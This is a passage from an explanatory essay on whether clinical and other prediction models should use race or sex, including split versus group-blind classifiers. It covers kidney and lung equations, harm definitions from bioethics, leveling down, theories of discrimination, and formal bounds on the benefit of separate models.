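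Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine can reduce both errors. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys clear, and its level varies much less by race. The researchers' equation that combined the two, without race, was more accurate than either test alone and left smaller differences between the groups. It requires a second, more expensive blood test. A judge looking for a race-neutral alternative would probably consider this equation first.

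In September 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the 2021 equation for all American laboratories, along with wider use of cystatin C. In 2022 the national transplant network prohibited hospitals from using race to calculate eGFR for the waiting list. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 more than 14,000 candidates had received extra time, about two years on average.

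This correction also treats patients differently by race, because the multiplier had applied only to Black patients. A white patient who moved down the list could object that the network gave others an advantage because of their race. The network could reply that it is undoing a specific disadvantage that a racial rule caused. That defense works only if the old equation broke the law, which is unsettled. A hospital that withdraws a group-specific model may therefore still face legal risk.

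### Lung function and the meaning of normal

A spirometer measures how much air a patient's lungs can push out, and the doctor compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same height, age and sex. The standard 2012 reference equations also had separate versions for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. The expected values for Black people were lower because healthy Black volunteers had lower readings on average. Lung damage from polluted air, poverty or poor childhood nutrition may partly explain those lower readings, in which case the equations treated that damage as normal.

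In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative, the international group behind the equations, released a single version that does not use race, and the American Thoracic Society endorsed it the next year. Suppose a Black woman breathes out 2.5 liters in one second, and the new version raises her expected value from 3.0 liters to 3.3 liters. Her result falls from 83% of normal to 76%. The Department of Veterans Affairs compensates veterans for several lung diseases at 80% or below, so she may now receive a payment if she is a veteran with one of those diseases, but she may fail the medical examination if she is applying to be a firefighter.

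Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated the new equation's effects using records of 369,077 people from American and British health surveys and the US transplant list. In the United States, the equation could change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. Diagnoses of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

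The two sets of equations predicted later illness and death almost equally well, and their scores on the same ranking measure differed by at most 0.011 for any outcome. Race therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, but it had a large effect on who received a diagnosis, a job or a payment. In a setting like this, accuracy gives little reason to keep race, and the choice between equations is mainly about who should bear the consequences of a threshold.

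### Where removing race makes predictions worse

The case for keeping race in the model is stronger for colorectal cancer. After treatment, patients need follow-up tests in case the cancer returns, and a risk model can help decide how often. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues built such models from the records of 4,230 patients in a large health system in Southern California. They compared a group-blind model, a coupled model, a model with interactions between race and the clinical variables, and separate models for each racial or ethnic group.

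The researchers then looked at patients whose cancer did return and calculated the share whom each model had rated as low risk. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Patients | Group-blind | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 12.0% (6.0–18.6) | 9.2% (3.9–14.9) |
| Non-Hispanic white | 3.1% (0.8–6.2) | 7.9% (4.3–11.9) |

Khor and colleagues concluded that leaving out race could worsen bias, and found that the coupled model was also better calibrated across groups. But more than half of the narrowing in this table came from the model missing more recurrences in white patients. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of either change is uncertain. A hospital that took the duty to avoid harm seriously would want to know whether lowering the threshold for follow-up would catch more recurrences in both groups.

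Neither the interactions nor the separate models improved fairness further, probably because the groups were too small. The study had 554 Black patients and 490 of Asian or Pacific Islander origin, and cancer returned in only some of them. The Pooled Cohort Equations may have performed poorly for Black adults for the same reason. If race helps a clinical model, adding it as an input to one model is often safer than splitting the data by race.

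A race coefficient may also make up for poor records. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied 77,836 adults without colorectal cancer. A family history of the disease was a better predictor for white participants than for Black participants, whose family histories are less reliably documented. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them earlier access to screening.

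Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a family history raises a person's risk from 1% to 4%, that a fifth of people have one, and that clinics record it for every white patient who has it but only half of the Black patients who do. White patients with nothing on record have a 1% risk. Among 1,000 Black patients, 900 have nothing on record, and 100 of those have a family history that the clinic missed. Their average risk is

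(800 × 1% + 100 × 4%) / 900 = 1.3%

The same blank entry therefore indicates a higher risk for a Black patient, and a group-blind model can't account for this difference. Race here provides information about the clinic's records, not about biology. Better record-keeping would remove the need to use race, but patients who need a screening decision this year can't wait for those improvements.

British practice fits this evidence fairly well. QRISK3, the heart-risk calculator that the National Health Service recommends, has separate equations for men and women and still uses ethnicity. This raises the estimated risk of many South Asian patients and makes them more likely to be offered statins. But in 2021 the body that writes the service's guidelines dropped the ethnic adjustment for kidney function, which had made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier. Both decisions give more care to the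 minority patients concerned, although a white patient just below the threshold for statins might still object to the use of ethnicity.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (2025), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues took models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer that include race and averaged race out of them. The resulting predictions were poorly calibrated for some groups, but at least 95% of people would have received the same decision about screening or treatment with or without race in the model.

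Most of the others lost little, because their risk was close to the threshold. If treatment has benefit b for a person who would otherwise fall ill, and its side effects and inconvenience amount to harm c, the expected gain for a patient with risk r is b·r − c. The gain is zero at the threshold t = c/b, so the loss from a wrong decision is b × |r − t|. With a threshold of 7.5%, withholding treatment from a patient whose true risk is 8.5% causes a loss of 0.01b. The loss is 0.125b for a patient with a 20% risk, but few errors from leaving out race are large enough to deny such a patient treatment.

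The calculation assumes that the models with race are correct and that anyone above the threshold can have treatment. The researchers found that race may matter more when supply is limited. Giving a place to one patient then means denying it to another, who may be far above the point where treatment is worthwhile. A hospital's best medical argument for using race as an input would therefore be in rationing, but the legal objection is also strongest there because helping one patient means denying treatment to another.

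## Deciding whether greater accuracy benefits the person classified

Patients usually want a prediction to be right, but a loan applicant or a defendant may prefer a mistake in their favor. The difference matters because the main ethical argument for split classifiers comes from medicine and holds only if the people being classified benefit from accuracy.

### How medical duties became accuracy requirements

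The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the relevant duties in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. Beneficence is the duty to prevent and remove harm and to do good, which includes weighing an action's benefits against its harms.

The duty not to harm (non-maleficence) is stricter than the duty to help (beneficence). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, Beauchamp explains that people must follow rules against harm impartially and that such rules can justify legal prohibitions. Rules of beneficence leave more room to favor some people over others, and they rarely justify punishing someone who falls short. Some philosophers, such as Bernard Gert, deny that there is any general duty of beneficence. But even Gert accepts that professional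 roles can create one, so a hospital owes its patients help that a bank doesn't obviously owe its applicants.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, turned the two duties into requirements about accuracy. Beneficence became a duty to give each group the most accurate model, and non-maleficence a duty to harm no group in the process. Wang and colleagues later adopted much the same reading. The argument for split classifiers then runs as follows:

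1. Doctors must not harm their patients and should do their best for them.
2. Patients are better off with more accurate predictions.
3. A hospital therefore harms a group by giving it a less accurate model than it would otherwise have had, and does its best for the group by giving it the most accurate one available.
4. A group-blind model can be less accurate for a group than a model of its own.
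5. Where the law allows it, the hospital should therefore use separate models, as long as no group ends up with a worse one.

Ustun and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with two invented groups in which the same facts point to opposite outcomes. Group A has 604 people and group B has 600. The error rates are:

| Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, fewest errors overall | 33% | 67% |
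| Group-blind, equal errors required | 50% | 50% |
| Split | 33% | 33% |

Because group A is slightly larger, the model with the fewest errors overall fits A and is wrong about two thirds of B. Requiring equal error rates lowers B's error rate but raises A's. Training a separate model for each group gives B the lowest error rate it can have and keeps A's as low as under the first model. If these were patients, either group-blind model would be hard to defend ethically.

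### When people want the model to be right

Ustun and colleagues treat the second step as a condition, limiting their guarantees to settings where people prefer accurate models. They consider parity between groups the better aim in hiring and sentencing. They apply this condition less carefully in their experiments. Two of their five datasets record whether defendants were arrested again, and a defendant who will be arrested again has little reason to want an accurate prediction.

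Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, puts invented numbers on such a case. A parole board keeps prisoners with a high-risk label and releases the rest. The values for the prisoner are:

| Model's label | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, stays in prison | −100 | −200 |
| Low risk, goes free | +100 | +100 |

Greater accuracy helps people whose preferred decision depends on the truth. A patient, for example, wants a drug if a heart attack is coming but would rather avoid the side effects if it isn't. A prisoner wants to be labeled as someone who won't reoffend, whatever the truth is. That label leaves a prisoner who would not reoffend 300 points better off than the opposite label, and one who would reoffend 200 points better off.

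A loan example shows what this means for split classifiers. Suppose a group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. A lender replaces its group-blind model with split classifiers, and the results for this group change as follows:

| | Group-blind | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 760 | 740 |
| Would repay, refused | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 120 | 60 |
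| Would default, refused | 80 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 88% |
| Refused | 12% | 20% |

The new model is more accurate for the group, so it passes the test of non-maleficence and does better on beneficence. But a lender using it refuses 80 more people, 20 of whom would have repaid. If the lender earns 1 on each good loan and loses 5 on each default, its profit from the group rises from 160 to 440. Most of the benefit goes to the lender, while the main effect on applicants is that more of them are refused. Coots and colleagues found the same pattern for Black borrowers when they added race to a lending model.

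Now suppose the same table describes patients. "Default" becomes a heart attack, and "refused" becomes "given a preventive drug". The new model gives the drug to 140 of the 200 people who would otherwise have a heart attack, up from 80, and another 20 people take it needlessly. Most patients would welcome the change, although the numbers are the same as in the loan example.

The best reason for preferring equality in lending and sentencing is that the person classified may not benefit from greater accuracy. A hospital can tell a patient that using her sex led to better treatment. A lender can tell a refused applicant only that using hers saved it money, which gives her no reason to accept different treatment. Equal treatment at least requires the lender to judge her as it would anyone else with her record. Equal error rates protect people who would have repaid, because the lender can't concentrate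 its mistakes on the creditworthy members of one group.

The division by sector is still too simple. Defaulting can cost borrowers their homes, so some of the 60 people whom the new model stopped from taking a bad loan are better off. Let g be what a borrower gains from a loan they can repay and d what they lose by defaulting. The group's total well-being changes by

60d − 20g

which is positive if d is more than a third of g. That is plausible for a mortgage. It is less plausible for a small unsecured loan, where a borrower who defaults damages their credit record but has already spent the money.

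Prediction can also help defendants. A probation service might use a risk score to offer drug treatment or housing, and someone who is likely to reoffend would then want the service to know. The same risk score can be used for "assistive" decisions, which give people something they would not otherwise have, or for "punitive" ones, which impose a burden. Leben takes this useful distinction from Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing models.

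Medicine has the reverse problem when care is scarce, because a patient waiting for a kidney benefits from looking sicker. A hospital that defends separate models for protected groups on grounds of accuracy is then appealing to the interests of the people who run the queue or of the other patients in it. That may be a good defense, but it differs from the one Ustun and colleagues offer.

The model with the fewest errors isn't necessarily the best one for patients. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that for a cancer affecting fewer than 1% of people, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model that flags 50 people, including 9 of those 10, makes 42 errors and is 95.8% accurate. One that flags nobody makes 10 errors and is 99% accurate, but it misses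 every cancer, so patients would prefer the first model. Before claiming that separate models benefit a group, a developer therefore has to weigh missed cases against false alarms as the patients would.

### What counts as harm

Whether a model harms a group can depend on what the model is compared with. Suppose a hospital's group-blind model is wrong about 10% of white patients and 20% of Black patients, and using a separate model for each group would cut these rates to 6% and 18%. Neither group would be worse off than under the group-blind model. But if the hospital could cut the error rate for Black patients to 12% by collecting more of their records, the separate models would serve them worse than a model it could have built. The gap between the groups' error rates would also grow, from 10 to 12 percentage points.

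It matters whether the missing six points are a harm or only a missed benefit, because the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to benefit. Comparing a new model only with the existing one also makes the answer depend on which model was used before. By that comparison, a hospital that withdraws accurate separate models harms the groups that lose accuracy, but a hospital that never had them does nothing wrong.

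One could also compare people's lives instead of error rates. *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* argues that judging whether an algorithm is fair requires asking how its design and use change people's well-being compared with the alternative. By this standard, a more accurate model does harm if the staff who use it respond badly to its predictions. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more skeptical, seeing only a "nebulous relationship" between an algorithm's statistics and what happens to people. A hospital with separate models can partly address this doubt by tracking its patients' outcomes.

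Leben uses "non-maleficence" for a different rule, under which groups must suffer equally from a model's harmful errors but need not benefit equally from it. For a punitive decision, the harmful errors are false positives. His hypothetical parole model breaks the rule because it labels as dangerous 9.7% of the white prisoners who would not reoffend (30 of 310) and 16.7% of the Black prisoners who would not (10 of 60).

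Suppose split classifiers cut these rates to 5% and 15% and left all other errors unchanged. They would meet Ustun and colleagues' standard because both groups would be better off, but they would move further from Leben's because the gap would grow from 7 points to 10. A prison could meet Leben's standard by detaining about 22 more harmless white prisoners, which Ustun and colleagues would count as harm. Readers therefore need to know which rule a report applied to interpret its claim that a model "satisfies non-maleficence." Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) warn in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* that principles borrowed from bioethics are easy to confuse with principles from moral philosophy.

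Leben himself raises two objections to the rule. It ignores unequal benefits, however large. For example, the parole model wrongly frees 36% of the Black prisoners who would reoffend but only 7% of the white ones. It also ignores the public, whom those prisoners may hurt. According to Carnegie Mellon University, his later book, *AI Fairness* (2025), instead draws on the political philosopher John Rawls and rests on principles including autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact.

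A model that is more accurate for a group can be worse for many of its members. Suppose a group-blind model is wrong about 200 of 1,000 women, and the women's model is wrong about 150. The new model might correct 150 of the old errors and make 100 new ones. Ustun and colleagues say that a majority of each group would choose its own model under their two tests, rationality and envy-freeness. Here that majority is 150 of the 250 women whose prediction changes, and the other 100 go from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

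Whether the hospital harmed those 100 women depends on the definition of harm. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a doctor chooses a treatment with a worse expected result than an alternative, given what is known about the patient. If the wrong predictions led to worse care, the 100 women suffered counterfactual harm. They did not suffer interventionist harm, because the women's model was the better choice for each of them given the information available.

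Some statisticians equate "first, do no harm" with avoiding counterfactual harm. Sarvet and Stensrud object that medical ethics doesn't interpret the principle this way when outcomes are uncertain. Beauchamp and Childress ask whether a doctor who exposes a patient to risk has met a standard of due care. If two drugs do equally well in trials, a doctor who prescribes either one has met that standard, even if each drug kills some patients whom the other would have saved. Beauchamp, in *beneficência*, similarly writes that doctors who promise to do no harm usually mean that they will do more good than harm, not that they will never cause any.

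Sarvet and Stensrud also show a drawback of avoiding counterfactual harm. People who want to avoid it may give more weight to hurting a patient by acting than to failing to save one, and a policy built on that weighting will generally let more patients die. In the example, a hospital that counted each new error twice would weigh the 100 new errors as 200 against the 150 corrected ones. It would keep the group-blind model, and 50 more women would get a wrong prediction.

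Another objection is that nobody can observe how a patient would have done under the treatment she didn't get. This objection is weaker for prediction models, because a hospital can run both models on the same records and list every woman whose prediction differs. It still can't see how a different decision would have affected her.

Sarvet and Stensrud do not endorse either definition, but the interventionist one suits this problem better because a hospital can act on it. If most of the 100 women are over 75, the hospital can learn this from its own data, and from then on, using the women's model for older women is harm under the interventionist definition too. This is why Ustun and colleagues apply their requirements to the smallest groups that the recorded attributes define, such as older women, as well as to women as a whole.

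A split model can make fewer errors and still do more harm if the outcome it predicts, such as arrests, is a poor measure of what matters. In healthcare, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe systems that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Minority patients had less access to care, so their care cost less and the systems underestimated their needs.

If a model predicts cost as a proxy for illness, splitting it by race would make it worse. Suppose equally ill patients cost $10,000 a year if they are white and $7,000 if they are Black, and two thirds of patients are white. A group-blind model predicts $9,000 for everyone, while split classifiers predict $10,000 and $7,000. If a program of extra care admits patients with predicted costs above $8,000, the group-blind model admits all of them and the split classifiers exclude every Black patient. No test of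 accuracy would detect the problem, because the split classifiers predict cost exactly. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) state in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that their method assumes trustworthy labels, and Ustun and colleagues' argument needs the same assumption.

**Stigma.** Separate models may also stigmatize a group. Mittelstadt and colleagues list stigma and loss of solidarity among the harms that performance measures miss. Giving every group its own model may not remove the stigma. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defense of a prison policy that separated new inmates by race. California argued that it segregated all races equally, but the Court held that this did not make the policy neutral. Whether a separate model stigmatizes a group also depends on the attribute and the setting. Few women would be insulted by a heart-risk equation for women,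 but a parole model for Black prisoners would imply an old and damaging claim about them.

### Parity, the worst-off group and leveling down

A developer who can't or won't train separate models for each group needs a rule for trading one group's accuracy against another's in a single model. One such rule, a parity constraint, requires some rate, such as the share of correct predictions, to be equal across groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, fairness on some accounts is a comparison between groups, while on others an inaccurate algorithm is unfair whether or not it treats groups alike. On the second view, there is no reason to worsen one group's predictions to match another's.

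Martinez and colleagues propose a compromise called minimax Pareto fairness. They call a model Pareto-efficient if no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for one. Among the efficient models, they choose the one with the lowest error for the worst-off group:

h* = argmin over efficient h of max over groups a of rₐ(h)

Here rₐ(h) is the average error, or more generally the average loss, of model h on group a. The method uses group membership in training but doesn't need it when the model is in use.

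A model with equal errors across groups can match h* for some groups, but it cannot have a lower error than h* for any group. By definition, h* has the lowest possible worst-group error. When all groups have the same error, that error is also the worst-group error, so it must be at least as high as the worst-group error under h*.

An experiment from 2019 shows how much the two rules can differ. Using notes on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, Martinez and colleagues predicted who would die. They divided patients by age, race and whether they in fact survived, which made eight groups. They trained an ordinary model, then an efficient model with the smallest gap between groups, and finally adjusted the efficient model to even out its errors by age and race. The shares of correct predictions for four of the groups, and for all patients, were:

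| Patients | Ordinary | Efficient, smallest gap | Evened out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, under 55, non-white | 99.1% | 83.4% | 71.6% |
| Survived, over 55, non-white | 97.5% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Died, under 55, white | 32.6% | 83.3% | 73.6% |
| Died, over 55, non-white | 21.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% |
| All patients | 89.5% | 75.7% | 71.9% |

The ordinary model missed most of the deaths. The efficient model caught more of them but was less accurate for survivors, a tradeoff a hospital might reasonably make. The final adjustment made no such tradeoff, because average accuracy fell in all eight groups, although in several the drop was smaller than the margin of error.

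Philosophers call this "leveling down", meaning that a policy achieves equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it is a normal result of parity constraints. These constraints limit only the gap between groups, so developers look for the most accurate model that closes it. Accuracy falls least when they change the decisions the model is least sure about, in both groups. In a cancer-screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients, this means relabeling some borderline Black patients as high risk, which helps them, and some borderline white patients as low risk, which helps nobody. The researchers ran examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, and in both the gap closed partly because results got worse for the group that had been doing better.

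American courts have sometimes accepted leveling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The closure took the pools away from white residents without benefiting Black residents, and it was another sign of the city's contempt for Black residents.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace parity with a minimum standard for every group, such as catching at least 80% of cancers. Worsening one group's results then never helps to meet the standard. Using US census data, they raised the rate at which a model gave women the favorable prediction until it matched the men's rate, which didn't change. This lowered the model's overall accuracy. Their method uses a separate cut-off for each group, so it is disparate treatment, which rules it out for race or sex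 in employment tests and lending.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to leveling down only where one group's loss does nothing for another, as in cancer screening. If a lender has money for 500 loans, refusing some men frees money for women, and the question is who should get it. They also allow that leveling down can serve as a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer might likewise hold back a model that works well only for men until it works well for women too.

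Split classifiers avoid much of this problem. Changing the women's model doesn't affect the men's, so no group has to give up accuracy for another. With enough data, the best model for each group is also the minimax Pareto choice. But Wang and colleagues warn that with little data, a group's own model may be worse than a shared one. Where people want accuracy and the law permits separate models, a parity constraint that makes one group's predictions worse is therefore hard to justify.

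### Whether an accurate model can still wrong someone

Even if a split classifier is lawful, predicts the right outcome and leaves no group with a less accurate model, philosophers disagree about whether it could wrong someone, because they disagree about what makes discrimination wrong.

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as less than full moral equals. Whether it demeans them depends on history and social context. A principal who seats pupils by the first letter of their surnames demeans nobody, but one who seats Black and white pupils on opposite sides of the hall does, even if every seat is equally good. Neither good intentions nor accuracy changes this. On this view, a sex-specific heart model is harmless, while an accurate parole model for Black prisoners would demean them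 even if it shortened some of their sentences. The weakness of the account is that people disagree about what a practice expresses. Some Black patients saw the race multiplier in the equation for kidney function as an insult, while many doctors saw it as a technical correction.

Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that discrimination is wrong in itself when the decision-maker's reasoning shows disrespect, either by giving someone's interests too little weight or by failing to treat them as an individual who makes their own choices. On his account, using statistics about groups is not automatically disrespectful, but the decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has chosen to live and must not treat the person's future choices as already determined by their group.

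This test separates two uses of sex that look identical in code. A heart disease model predicts something that happens to people, so using sex implies no judgment of their character, whereas a recidivism model predicts what people will choose to do. The federal prison tool PATTERN counts evidence of a prisoner's choices, such as his conduct, but it also scores men differently from women, and Eidelson's account gives a male prisoner at least some grounds for complaint. A model that used sex and ignored conduct would be much worse.

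In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong, when it is wrong, because it makes people worse off, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. An insulting but harmless distinction would not be wrong on this account, though an insult can itself be a harm. Greater accuracy matters only through its effects on people. Suppose that with separate credit models, a poor group gets 20 fewer good loans and a richer group gets 30 more. If every loan counts equally, the change does more good than harm. If a loss to the poor group counts double, the harm outweighs the benefit by 40 to 30, and the lender has wronged the people it refused, even though its predictions improved for both groups.

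Lippert-Rasmussen's account has the same difficulty as non-maleficence, since a person is worse off only compared with some alternative. A woman denied credit under the women's model may be worse off than under a group-blind model but better off than if the lender had never opened a branch in her town. She would be worse off whether or not she learned that the lender had used her sex, so keeping the separate models secret would not make using them less wrong.

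## Measuring how much separate models improve prediction

Even where the law allows separate models and people want accurate predictions, a developer still has to find out how much accuracy the separate models add. The invented example from Ustun and colleagues, in which the same facts point to opposite outcomes in two groups, is small enough to recompute by hand. Two yes-or-no facts describe each person, so there are four possible records. The table shows how many of the people with each record had the outcome:

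| Facts true of the person | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 of 151 | 100 of 150 | 150 of 301 |
| Only the first | 101 of 151 | 50 of 150 | 151 of 301 |
| Only the second | 101 of 151 | 50 of 150 | 151 of 301 |
| Both | 101 of 151 | 50 of 150 | 151 of 301 |

The most accurate model for a group predicts the more common outcome in each row. Group A's model misclassifies 50 people per row, or 200 of 604 (33%). Group B's model makes the opposite prediction in every row and misclassifies 200 of 600 (33%). A pooled model, trained on everyone without group membership, follows the last column. It therefore makes the same predictions as group A's model and misclassifies 100 people per row in group B, or 400 of 600 (67%).

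The majority in each row of the last column depends on one person. The pooled model makes 600 errors among 1,204 people, and the opposite model, which fits group B, would make 604.

The gain from using separate models depends on which blind model the developer compares them with. Separate models reduce group B's error by 33 percentage points relative to the pooled model. But a blind model could instead follow group A's majority in two rows and group B's in the other two. It would be wrong about 302 of 604 people in A and 300 of 600 in B, or 50% of each group, and no blind model can do noticeably better for both. Relative to this model, separate models reduce the error of the worst-off group by only 17 points.

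### The benefit-of-splitting

Wang and colleagues use this stricter comparison. Let Lₛ(h) be the loss of model h on group s, meaning some measure of how wrong it is. The benefit-of-splitting is

ε = min over h of [max over s of Lₛ(h)] − max over s of [min over h of Lₛ(h)]

For the first term, the developer picks the one blind model that makes the loss of the worst-off group as small as possible. For the second, each group gets the model that is best for it, and the term is the loss of whichever group is then worst off. The definition assumes that the developer knows the true risks exactly, as if from unlimited data. Under that assumption the benefit cannot be negative:

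1. Take any blind model h. A group's own best model has the lowest loss of all models for that group, and h is one of those models, so h cannot have a lower loss for the group.
2. Since this is true of both groups, the larger of h's two losses is at least as large as the larger of the two losses under separate models.
3. Since this is true of every blind model, it is true of the best one, so ε ≥ 0.

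The proof only requires the blind and separate models to come from the same pool of candidates, so it also applies to a developer who uses logistic regression for all of them.

The benefit can be zero even when one group gains. Suppose the best blind model has a 20% error rate for each group, and separate models have error rates of 20% for men and 10% for women. The worst-off group's error rate is still 20%, so the benefit is zero, although women's error rate has halved. A developer should report each group's loss as well as the benefit.

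For a worked example, suppose that half of women and half of men have a symptom, and that their risks of a disease are:

| | Women's risk | Men's risk | Best blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the symptom | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Without it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Under absolute loss, the average distance between the prediction and the person's true risk, the blind model is off by 0.1 for everyone. Separate models are exactly right, so the benefit is 0.1. No blind model can bring both groups' losses below 0.1. Whatever it predicts for people with the symptom, its distances from 0.8 and 0.6 add up to at least 0.2, and the same is true of its distances from 0.2 and 0.4 for people without the symptom. The two groups' losses therefore add up to at least 0.2, so one of them must be at least 0.1.

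A benefit of 0.1 can leave the number of wrong diagnoses unchanged. If the hospital only wants a yes-or-no answer, all three columns give "yes" with the symptom and "no" without it. That answer is wrong for 20% of women and 40% of men whether or not the hospital splits the model. But if the hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 65%, it will treat every man with the symptom under the blind model and none of them under the men's model. The developer should therefore choose a loss that matches the decision. For diagnosis, Wang and colleagues suggest the false error rate, which is the larger of the false positive and false negative rates.

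Averaging over the whole population can also hide the benefit of separate models. If women are only 10% of patients, the blind model with the lowest average loss predicts men's risks for everyone. It is exactly right for men and off by 0.2 for women, so its average loss is 0.02. Separate models could therefore reduce average loss by at most 0.02.

### Different risks and overlapping features

The size of the benefit depends on how much the link between features and outcome differs between the groups, and on how far their features overlap. Wang and colleagues prove upper limits on the benefit that depend on both. Let y₀(x) and y₁(x) be the two groups' true risks for people with record x. Under absolute loss, the benefit is at most the smaller of

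½ × average of |y₁(x) − y₀(x)|, in whichever group this is larger

√(average of (y₁(x) − y₀(x))²) × √(1 − TV), in whichever group this is smaller

TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions. It is 0 if every record is equally common in both groups and 1 if no record occurs in both.

If the link is the same in both groups, both limits are zero because one model fits both groups. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the benefit is exactly half the average difference in risk. In the symptom example, the average difference is 0.2, so the benefit is 0.1. If the groups' features do not overlap at all, the benefit is zero, however much the risks differ.

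The symptom example shows why overlap matters. Suppose the four risks stay the same, but 90% of women and 10% of men have the symptom. A blind model can predict 0.8 for people with the symptom and 0.4 for people without it. If the groups are of similar size, most people with the symptom are women and most people without it are men. The predictions are exactly right for 90% of each group and off by 0.2 for the rest, so the loss is 0.02 for both. The benefit has fallen from 0.1 to 0.02, even though the risks are unchanged. TV is 0.8, and the second formula gives a limit of 0.2 × √0.2, or about 0.09, so the true benefit can be well below the limit.

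A model of this kind works because the symptom partly gives away the patient's sex, which raises a legal question of its own.

### Why a flexible blind model can remove the benefit

A blind model can exploit a lack of overlap only if it is flexible enough. Wang and colleagues show this with an example, recast here as a blood test. Suppose women's results cluster around 10 and men's around 20, both with a standard deviation of 1. Women are ill if their result is above 10, and men are ill if theirs is below 20, so half of each group is ill.

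The first example is a threshold model, which labels people as ill either above or below a single value. "Ill above 10" is right about every woman, but it labels almost every man as ill and is wrong about half of them. "Ill below 20" is right about every man but wrong about half of the women, and "ill above 15" is wrong about half of each group. Separate thresholds for women and men make no errors, so the benefit of splitting is 0.5.

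If the same patients are instead classified by a model that can use an interval, the rule "ill between 10 and 20" is right about practically everyone, and the benefit of separate models is close to zero.

Neural networks can come close to such solutions. For a simple network with k hidden units, Wang and colleagues prove a limit like the second formula above plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so quadrupling the number of units halves the extra term. A large gain from splitting may therefore mean that the blind model was too simple. If a hospital has to convince a court that it could not do as well without race, the other side can ask whether it tried a more flexible blind model.

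Making a blind model more flexible doesn't always help. In the original symptom example, where half of each sex has the symptom, every blind model has a loss of at least 0.1 for one group, no matter how complex it is or how many patients' records the hospital has.

### What changes when data are limited

With few records, a group's own model can be worse than a shared one. Return to the original symptom example, and suppose that the blind model has learned its predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 from a very large number of patients. The hospital has records of only a few men, and the men's model simply predicts the share of them who were ill. Chance moves that share away from the true risk, on average by:

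| Men on record with the symptom | Average error of the men's model | Error of the blind model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The men's model breaks even at about 15 men with the symptom and another 15 without it. The number of men needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. Ten yes-or-no inputs make 1,024 possible records, and a model that treats each one separately would need about 15,000 men for the same precision. With fewer, it overfits, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its small sample.

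Wang and colleagues account for this by widening their limits on the benefit by a complexity term:

Ω = 4 × √((2D × ln(6n) + 2 × ln(8/δ)) / n)

Here n is the size of the smaller group and δ is the chance that the limits fail. D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is 11 for a linear yes-or-no model with ten inputs. For that model, with 10,000 people in the smaller group and δ at 5%, Ω is 0.64, which is far too large to be useful because losses only range from 0 to 1. Reducing Ω to 0.1 would take about 550,000 people in each group. The formula is too conservative for planning a study, but it shows that using a simpler model reduces Ω, while adding records only to the larger group does not.

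The researchers then tested their theory on 40 public datasets from OpenML, an online collection. Like Dwork and colleagues, they used the first yes-or-no column as a stand-in for the protected attribute. They trained blind and separate models, using both logistic regressions and decision trees up to seven levels deep. The blind models were trained to minimize the loss of the worst-off group. For each dataset, the researchers also measured how often the two groups' models disagreed and how much the groups' features overlapped.

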